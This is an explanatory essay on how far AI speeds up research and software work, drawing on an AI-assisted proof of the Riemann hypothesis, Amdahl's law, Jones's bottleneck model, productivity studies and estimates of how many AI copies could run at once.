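Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

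The checkers looked for several ways in which a Lean file could be misleading. Two comparison tools confirmed that the statement proved matches Mathlib's existing definition and isn't a slightly different, easier one. To check for hidden assumptions, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled all 175,187 modules of the proof and found that its five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

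Lean's kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written other versions in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Several of these versions accepted the proof. On 22 November a few checks were still running, including another pass through the complete proof with Lean's standard kernel, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the finished checks had found no errors.

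The theorems that Sutherland checked also cover the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to Riemann's. They do not cover extensions of the hypothesis to wider families of functions.

The proof could be wrong only if several errors had coincided, which is extremely unlikely. Alpöge's employer had floated on the stock market the day before he announced the proof. That is a reason for caution about the account of how he and Claude found it, which Lean can't verify. It gives no reason to doubt the proof itself, because outsiders can check it on their own computers.

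Alpöge's note, quoted in IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), describes months of work with Claude and lists steps in October and November, the last on 16 November. He wrote the Lean version with Claude over about six weeks. He says he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude suggested how long one chain of constructions in the argument should be. He admits he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics in his own proof.

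The work had also begun before October. By August, Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a smaller result about the zeta function's zeros. Two of the company's mathematicians, including Alpöge, then examined that result. At the time, Anthropic did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a full proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

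It is hard to say how much human time the proof replaced, because no person had found one in 167 years. The nearest comparison is with Alessandro Masullo, who released his own attempt on the same day after nearly 12 years of work without AI. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Masullo's former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, found the draft credible, though it was incomplete. Twelve years is about a hundred times as long as six weeks, but Masullo followed a different route, and the six weeks don't include Alpöge's training or the earlier work with Claude.

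Conrad also criticized Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, said he was excited that somebody had solved the problem but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. He notes in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof. That may change fairly soon, because an Anthropic team released a 76,000-line version on 25 November, less than 0.5% of the original length, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written guides for other mathematicians.

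### How much of the work people still did

The elapsed time of an AI project usually excludes the work people did before it began. The clearest case is OpenAI's claim in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about fluid flow. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says OpenAI reached its answer by the same route he and Alpöge had been following. The two had worked on related equations with several AI models for most of a year, making slow progress until a breakthrough in August.

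Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies. Either way, the paper acknowledges the joint work of mathematicians and AI models, as the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out. Timing only the agents would leave out the contribution of the people who found a promising route for them to follow.

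People also step in during the work. When OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", it also reported that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour research tasks still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). An intervention might be a one-line hint or an afternoon of repairs, so the figure doesn't show how much time the agents saved. An agent that gets stuck at night may also have to wait until morning for someone to help.

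The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem needed far less help, probably because their goal was completely precise and Lean checked every step. Research tasks at companies rarely have either advantage.

### Which kinds of work have shrunk

The table gives the human part and the estimated human time for each project. A dash means that there is no reliable figure.

| Project | Elapsed time | Instances | Human part | Cost | Human time for the same work |
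|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun in Rust | 11 days | 64 in the main stage | One engineer designed and supervised the workflows | $165,000 | A small team for a year, by Sumner's estimate |
| C compiler | About two weeks | 16 | One researcher built the tests and the working environment | $20,000 | Probably months or years for a team |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 11 days | A team of agents | The one-line goal, some advice on priorities | – | A community effort of several years |
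| Two Erdős problems | Up to 3 days each | One main agent, with helpers | Choosing and stating the problems | Up to $300 each, excluding failed attempts | Perhaps months each |
| Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks, after earlier work | – | One mathematician chose and guided the approach | – | Unsolved for 167 years |

AI has done weeks of human work in minutes, but only for parts of a job. One such part is drafting code from an existing program, which AI did at this speed during the busiest moments of the Bun port, when dozens of instances worked in parallel. Another is reading large collections of documents. A person or a machine still has to make the code run or decide what the documents mean.

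AI has done months of human work in days or a couple of weeks when the goal was precise and a program could check progress. Examples include porting software, writing a standard kind of program and formalizing a known proof. These tasks are also easy to divide among many instances, so the whole project can go faster than a single agent could manage. AI has sometimes sped up original mathematics just as much, but a mathematician who picks a particular problem can't count on it, since the odds of solving one were about one in 34 at the budget used for the Erdős set.

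Other work still takes almost as long as it did before. An agent's speed makes no difference when it can't yet produce an acceptable result, as with most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. People also still need a long time to understand results. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and mathematicians now have thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to work through. Computers and a few dozen volunteers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, at least two more years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can have the prize.

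## What keeps faster thinking from giving equally fast results?

A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person speeds up only the parts of a project that consist of thinking. The other parts, such as growing cells, waiting for a permit or checking what the system wrote, then take up nearly all the time. In the software work measured so far, AI has made some tasks many times faster but has at best roughly doubled overall output.

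### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes a year and AI speeds up a share f of it by a factor of s. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before, so the project now takes (1 − f) + f/s of a year. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if part of it has to run in sequence. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

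The table applies the formula to a 50-week project, with AI a hundred times as fast as a person.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of the whole | New length | Speed-up if AI were infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 25.3 weeks | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 5.5 weeks | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 1 week | 100 |

When AI handles half the work, replacing the hundredfold system with an infinitely fast one saves less than two days. For three weeks' work to finish in ten minutes, everything that AI doesn't speed up has to fit into those ten minutes, and one phone call to a client could take that long.

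It is hard to estimate f, the share of a field's bottlenecks that AI could take on. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that this share is 90% for pure mathematics but only 30% for commercial aviation. If so, even perfect AI would speed up mathematics by a factor of 10 and aviation by a factor of 1.4. He offers these shares as illustrations and says they could change as AI improves.

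The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a biologist writes up her last experiment while the cells for the next one grow, writing faster doesn't get her the next result sooner.

### What stays slow

Amodei points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* that growing bacteria or other cells can take days or weeks, with no obvious way to speed it up. Animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years.

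Clinical trials are the best-known case. Moderna settled on the sequence of its Covid vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and US regulators authorized the vaccine in December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months.

Most trials take much longer than that because most drugs work only slightly better than the existing treatment. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raises one-year survival from 50% to 55%. If the drug raised survival to 80%, about 36 per group would be enough. Better drugs would shorten trials, since recruiting 72 people is much quicker than recruiting over 3,000. But doctors would still have to wait a year to see who survived.

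Building and shipping also add delays. Boeing's 787 first flew in December 2009, and US regulators certified it after another twenty months of testing. Duraisamy adds that an airline industry with a better design still has to set up new production lines, retrain pilots and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some work can't start without permission. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) explains that an economist who wants to use confidential US Census Bureau data must propose the project, wait for approval, work through a secure data centre and pass another review before publishing. Doing the statistical analysis faster doesn't shorten any of these steps.

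Finally, people have to check the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose developers adopted AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) tripled from early 2025 to April 2026, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

### Jones's model of research

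Amdahl's law treats f and s as given. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, built a model of research that adds a third quantity, the strength of the bottlenecks. One has to estimate what share of the research tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how far a shortfall in one task holds back the others. In simplified form:

progress ∝ [average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

Here r is how much of a task gets done, and θ sets the kind of average. At θ = 1 the average is the ordinary one, so doing very well at one task makes up for doing badly at another. At θ = −1 the average is the harmonic mean, which gives the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If two equally important tasks each start at 1 and one of them becomes infinite, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

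About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, such as equipment and buildings. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the laboratory also spends the money it saves on the remaining tasks and so does 1.5 times as much of them. If AI could improve only half of that third, Jones's method would give 1.44.

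Progress speeds up far more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The table uses Jones's formula with θ = −1 and starts from his assumption that machines already do half of all research tasks.

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Progress if machines become 100 times as productive | Progress if they become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 2.25 times |
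| 25% | 3.4 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 6.8 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 59 times | 225 times |
| All | 225 times | No limit |

The share of tasks AI can do matters more than how fast it does them. AI that is a hundred times as productive as people and does 90% of their tasks would speed up progress more than infinitely productive AI that does half of them. Jones thinks superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is mental work, but he expects a modest gain in drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

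The main uncertainty is the value of θ. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and put θ at about −1 for the median field. But that estimate is based on differences between people on research teams, and AI might combine with other inputs differently.

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2026) gave historical evidence that "Bottlenecks kill infinities". The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 in fifty years, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled. A statistics program does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics doesn't seem to advance ten times as fast as it used to.

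These comparisons are weaker evidence about AGI than about earlier tools. Statistics programs and telescopes each took over a narrow set of tasks, so they belong near the top of the table. AGI would belong further down, at least in fields that need few experiments.

### Amodei's fifty to a hundred years of biology

Amodei also expects results to speed up much less than thinking. Borrowing an idea from economics, he argues that more intelligence may not help when something else is in short supply, just as an air force short of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Progress can be limited by shortages such as a lack of good data, time for experiments or cooperation from people and institutions. He wants people to ask how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence".

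For biology and medicine, he predicts that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. That is about ten times the normal rate, or between five and twenty times if opposite ends of the two ranges are paired. Ten times is also the lowest speed he gives for a single copy, and he assumes millions of copies. His estimate therefore implies that most of the extra thinking would not speed up progress.

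He has reasons for expecting as much as a tenfold speedup. Over half of all progress in biology arguably comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique such as CRISPR gene editing. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that talent is scarce. Some of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realized for another 25 years that it could be used for general gene editing.

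This last argument looks stronger in hindsight than it is. We now know that those odd repeats in bacterial DNA deserved attention, but a biologist in 1990 had thousands of other oddities to choose from, and most of them led to no discovery. Amodei calls his figures guesses.

He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both are at least a hundred times the normal pace, so his doubt must be about how soon the first results can arrive. Amdahl's law limits how soon any one treatment can be ready. If a treatment needs five rounds of year-long experiments, it takes five years, however clever the people designing them are. But a thousand laboratories could develop a thousand different treatments in the same five years.

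### What happened when programmers got AI

Programmers don't have to wait for cells to grow, so software should show large gains if any field does.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known early experiment on whether AI speeds up software development, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether the developers could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

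That result comes from tools that are long out of date. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) found that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new developers took 4% less, though both margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to give up AI for the tasks where it helped most. One admitted to leaving out tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

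One solution is to compare two AI models and leave out the group without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a model-training program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is a 1.8-fold speed-up between two models released months apart, though on only one task.

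The time saved on a task can also overstate the benefit. In a study of 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff, METR (2026) estimated that AI made the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but the researcher who ran the study thought the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. People use AI to make things they would otherwise have done without. A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. If building it by hand would have taken two days, AI is counted as saving two days, even though the researcher might never have built it without AI.

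In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the gains extend from writing code to releasing a program. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with similar developers a year earlier.

| What they counted | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
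| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues blame the steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which means one can hardly replace the other. In Jones's formula, this corresponds to θ = −3. Making one of two equally important tasks infinitely productive would raise total output by only 26%, instead of doubling it.

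The count of releases may miss some of the benefit, because a large new version counts the same as a small one. But app stores show a similar pattern, with the number of new apps rising while total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

The company that He and colleagues studied did better. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to double their pull requests within a year, and gave them AI tools with no spending limit. By April 2026 the average number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase. The pull requests had also become larger, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces.

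AI probably did not cause the whole rise. He and colleagues' main estimate of its effect is a factor of 1.46, but two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of them statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Adopting AI also helped much less with old code than with new code.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at only 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures have different baselines, because staff already had some AI during the earlier period. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence and noted that a faster employee doesn't make the whole company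 equally fast.

The 1.9 estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

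### Can people remove the bottlenecks?

Amdahl's law assumes the slow share of the work is fixed, but people can change that share by redesigning the work. Amodei expects intelligence to provide ways around the other limits over time, such as better laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments.

Code review provides some evidence that human bottlenecks can be loosened quickly. As reviewers fell behind at He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84% in less than a year, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly. However, counting undone changes doesn't reveal security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

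Reorganizing also takes time. He and colleagues point out that the computers businesses bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also changed how they worked. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people on the final stages of a project, but nobody has yet measured how much this helps.

The Covid vaccines show that institutions can move much faster when they want to. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Amodei thinks approval should have taken about two months instead of nine. But US regulators wanted at least half of the volunteers in the final trials to have been observed for two months after their last dose. Approval within two months in total would have meant having much less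 safety data, and people would disagree about whether that was acceptable in a pandemic.

Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does in seconds what used to take a doctoral student years. AI can also forecast the weather a few days ahead very well. Duraisamy notes that both depended on earlier work in the physical world. He guesses that producing the protein data took 100,000 years of doctoral students' work, and the weather models learned from over fifty years of work on simulations and measurements. For a new kind of drug, no such data exist, so somebody has to do the experiments before an AI can learn to predict their results.

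Even a good simulation may leave the slowest step in place. Jones argues that AlphaFold won't make the discovery of cancer drugs ten times as fast, because knowing a protein's shape is an early step and most of the later ones are experiments. Drugs against ageing are even harder to test, since their effects take decades to appear. Researchers could shorten the wait with a blood test that predicts how long a patient will live, but they would have to check its predictions against how long people actually lived.

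## How many copies could be run at once?

Published estimates for a single AI company range from about 100,000 copies to more than 300 million. All of them come from the same division:

number of copies = available computing power / computing power per copy

Outsiders can estimate a company's stock of chips to within a factor of about two. They disagree far more about how much computing power one copy needs, especially if it has to do an expert's work.

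Engineers measure computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual point of comparison, can do about 10^15 FLOP a second.

### Reusing the chips that trained the model

Karnofsky's arithmetic is in a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra that compared AI with biological brains, he supposed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP a second. The computing that trained the system could then pay for

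10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 320 million years, or "several hundred million copies for about a year each". Karnofsky points out that this many copies would be over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took, which the footnote doesn't specify. If it took a year, the same chips could run 320 million copies at once. If the same training took three months, the company must have had four times as many chips, enough to run nearly 1.3 billion copies.

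Karnofsky's estimates of the computing power needed for training and running are for a system that arrives fairly early, around 2036. His estimate for running is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and substituting hers alone would cut the result to 32 million copies. But her central estimate for training is also much higher than his, and he notes that using both of hers would give even more copies, though at a later date.

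Training runs are still far smaller than 10^30 FLOP. Dean forecast that the largest would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP by early 2027. If that were enough to train a human-level system, Karnofsky's method would give about 6 million copies running for a year, or 600,000 using Cotra's estimate of the compute each copy needs. The higher number fits Amodei's statement that the resources used for training could run "millions of instances".

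The hardware that trained a language model can run many copies of it, for reasons that don't depend on how brains work. By a common rule of thumb, a model with N active weights needs about 6N FLOP to learn from one token and 2N to write one. Chips that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore write up to 45 trillion in the same time. If a person thinks roughly 240,000 tokens' worth of words in a working day, that output equals about 190 million working days of thinking, or some 800,000 working years. The model's size doesn't affect this result, because a bigger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run.

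In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the blogger devrandom (2024) reached a similar conclusion from actual hardware. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on clusters of about 24,000 H100 chips. One chip can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter version, so a cluster could run 1.2 million instances at 40 tokens a second each. That model was far below expert level, and devrandom assumed that the same ratio of instances to chips would hold for an AGI.

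The ratio is probably less favourable for newer models. Chips waste more of their capacity when running a model than when training one. Dean puts their efficiency in large training runs at about 40%, while Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for running a model. A growing share of training also consists of having the model attempt problems and learn from the results, which means that much of the computing power used for training already goes to running the model.

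### If a copy needs as much computing as a brain

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips and used about 480,000 of them to run models for its users and staff. Allowing for wasted capacity, those 480,000 could do around 10^25 FLOP a day, or 1.2 × 10^20 a second. If a human brain does 10^15 FLOP a second, OpenAI could have run about 116,000 copies of a model that needed as much computation as a brain, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

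Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its main estimate of 7 million workers, but its own numbers give a factor of 70. Even that overstates the gap, because the 7 million are people working eight-hour days, while the brain-sized copies would run around the clock. In 24 hours, 116,000 copies would do about 350,000 eight-hour days of work, a twentieth of the main estimate.

Nobody knows how many FLOP per second a brain performs. At Karnofsky's estimate of 10^14, the same chips could have run 1.2 million copies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated 10^20 to 10^21, at which OpenAI could have run one copy at most. But they were unsure how closely an AGI would resemble a brain, and gave an 80% chance that it would need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much compute as a brain. At a ten-thousandth of their lower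 estimate, OpenAI could have run about 12,000 copies.

Current models do at least some skilled work with far less computing than any of these figures would imply. GPT-5 needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's worth of METR's software tasks. Epoch AI estimates that each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so the day's work takes between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second would use 3 × 10^19 FLOP in eight hours, at least six times as much. At 10^20 FLOP a second, it would use at least hundreds of thousands of times as much.

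It's hard to see how human work in general could require 10^20 FLOP a second when so much programming gets done with less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that a brain may need all its computing for the work GPT-5 can't do, but the requirement would then apply only to that work.

### Counting tokens instead

Epoch AI's main estimate compares the number of tokens a company can produce in a day with the number needed to replace one person's working day. It doesn't use any comparison with the human brain. The result is expressed in worker-equivalents. One worker-equivalent is enough running AI to do as much as one person does in a working day, on tasks that AI can do.

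Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first divided 10^25 FLOP a day by the computing needed per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second started from the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT was sending each day. Assuming an average of 4,000 tokens per message, and another quarter from customers who connect their own software to the models, the total is 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

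The number of AI workers depends on how many tokens it takes to do one person's daily work. At the speed of human thought, 19 trillion tokens would support almost 80 million workers. At the rates GPT-5 used tokens on METR's tasks, they would support 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI companies together have around 10,000.

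Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, repeated the calculation in September 2026 for AI researchers in particular. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their estimate for OpenAI alone is

10^13 tokens a day / (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7

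That is 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate of tokens per day of research is off by a factor of ten.

Chan and colleagues' estimate doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's, because they followed the same method. They assumed about half as many tokens in total but got almost three times as many workers, because they assumed 500,000 tokens per worker per working day, while Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers implies 2.7 million. The 500,000 figure is the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research tasks. The models didn't necessarily accomplish what a researcher would in a day. A model that gave up early would write fewer tokens, which would make the estimated workforce larger.

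| Estimate | Computing available | Needed per copy or worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 10^30 FLOP in total | 10^14 FLOP a second | About 320 million copies for a year |
| devrandom, 2024 | 48 million tokens a second | 40 tokens a second | 1.2 million copies |
| Brain comparison, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP a day | 10^15 FLOP a second | About 116,000 copies |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 19 trillion tokens a day | 0.24 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
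| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | 10 trillion tokens a day | 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million workers (2 to 200 million) |

### Why some users count far more tokens

Some people who give agents real office work report much higher token counts. One rough estimate from 2026, based on a research firm's spending on Claude Opus 4.7, puts eight hours of an analyst's work at $7 to $30. At the firm's average price of about $1 per million tokens, that is 7 to 30 million tokens. Dividing Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens by those counts gives only 630,000 to 2.7 million workers.

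However, most of those tokens are text that the agent rereads. If an agent has 100,000 tokens of notes and files and rereads them at each of 100 steps, it reads 10 million tokens. If it writes 300 tokens per step, it writes 30,000. The company running the model saves the results of earlier reading, so it charges much less for rereading. Opus 4.7 costs $25 per million tokens written, $5 per million of new input and $0.50 per million of saved ("cached") input. The firm's programming agents read about 300 tokens for each one they wrote, and over 90% of that input was cached.

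Counting only the output tokens would be just as misleading, because the chips also have to process the input. With 300 input tokens for every output token, each worker's 30 million tokens include only about 100,000 of output, so 19 trillion output tokens would appear to be enough for 190 million workers.

Price can put both on the same scale. For $7 to $30, the firm could have bought 280,000 to 1.2 million written tokens. If the price reflects the computing used, 19 trillion tokens would be enough for 16 to 68 million workers, which is above Epoch AI's median rather than below it. This estimate is rough because prices include profit and the firm presumably chose tasks that agents do well.

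The same confusion affects companies' own statistics. Google recently said it was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI thought in its May 2026 analysis that this very likely included input tokens. If people typically send eight tokens for each one they get back, Google was generating only about 130 million a second.

### What a worker-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI stresses that 7 million worker-equivalents can't do the jobs of 7 million people, because every job includes tasks that AI can't do. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, therefore separates the number of "digital workers" available for automated tasks from the share of all tasks that AI can do. More chips increase the number of workers straight away, but not the share of tasks they can do.

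All these estimates also depend on the assumed cost of running an expert-level system. Chan and colleagues assume it would cost about the same as today's systems. Aschenbrenner reached his 100 million human equivalents by assuming that the price per token stays roughly flat as models improve. If an expert-level system needed ten times as much computing per token and five times as many tokens per task, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million would fall to 140,000.

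Claude Fable 5.2 currently costs ten times as much per written token as Kimi K2.6, a weaker open model. But Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of any given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The first expert-level system might therefore run in fairly small numbers and become plentiful a year or two later, as developers learn to run it more cheaply.

### Speed and number share one budget

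A company can use the same chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones, so the number of copies means little without their speed. Amodei describes millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Simply multiplying the two gives the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions of human workers, and more if one counts the hours people spend asleep.

Measured in tokens, the lower end of this range was already possible by late 2025. Ten times human thinking speed is about 84 tokens a second, and OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 2.6 million copies writing at that rate. At a hundred times human speed, the same number of tokens would be enough for only 260,000 copies.

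A copy that writes ten times as fast as a person thinks does less than ten people's work. At 84 tokens a second, it writes 7.3 million tokens in 24 hours. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 would need that many tokens to do what takes a person between one and nine working days. So 2.6 million copies of a model like GPT-5 would do the work of roughly 2 to 24 million people. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed would give a higher figure, 26 million, even without counting the work they do at night.

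Dean worked out the trade-off for 1,000 chips of a kind he expected a leading company to design for itself by 2027. Each chip would have 17.8 terabytes of fast memory. The weights of a model with ten trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes, and all the copies on a chip share them. He leaves another 11 terabytes for the results each copy saves as it reads. A copy with 20,000 tokens of text needs 25 gigabytes for these, so 440 copies fit on a chip.

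| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | One model per chip, 440 copies each | One model across ten chips, 10 copies each |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Multiple of human thinking speed | 5 | 160 |
| Tokens per second for all copies | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

Making each copy 30 times as fast reduces the number of copies by 99.8% and the total output by 93%. A company would accept this loss only for work that has to be done in sequence. Any claim that combines the largest possible number of copies with the highest possible speed is mixing figures from two different setups of the same chips.

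The forecast for *AI 2027* lies between these extremes. Dean's summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, or 50 million human equivalents. His detailed table gives 600,000 copies, or about 31 million human equivalents. Both totals are well within Amodei's range. Dean expects the copies to use only 6% of the company's computing, because research experiments, training and customers would need most of the rest.

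The table's 600,000 copies would write about 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than OpenAI was producing in 2025. Dean's much bolder prediction is that each copy would be a superintelligent researcher, running on a model a fifth the size of the one in his worked example.

### Memory and electricity

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's latest chips, the Blackwell series, could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. About 3.4 million of these chips had been sold by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing. The third column shows how many copies could run at once, calculated by dividing Epoch AI's totals by 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that users accept.

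| Text each copy has to keep in view | Tokens written per second, worldwide | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The number of copies falls 40-fold as the text gets longer, because each copy has more saved results to fetch from memory. A chatbot answering a short question is in the top row, but an agent several hours into a programming project may well be in the bottom row. The lower numbers therefore matter more for claims about AI doing experts' jobs.

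At 35 tokens a second, a copy writes about 3 million tokens in 24 hours. This is close to the 2.7 million per working day that Epoch AI's earlier estimate implies, so the number of copies here is also a fair guess at the number of worker-equivalents. But Kimi K2.6 is only about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, and a larger model would reduce the number of copies in every row.

Better design can reduce the memory each copy needs. Kimi compresses its saved results, so it needs about 0.65 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens, compared with 25 gigabytes in Dean's example. If companies use similar methods on their largest models, Dean's estimate of how many copies fit on a chip may be much too low.

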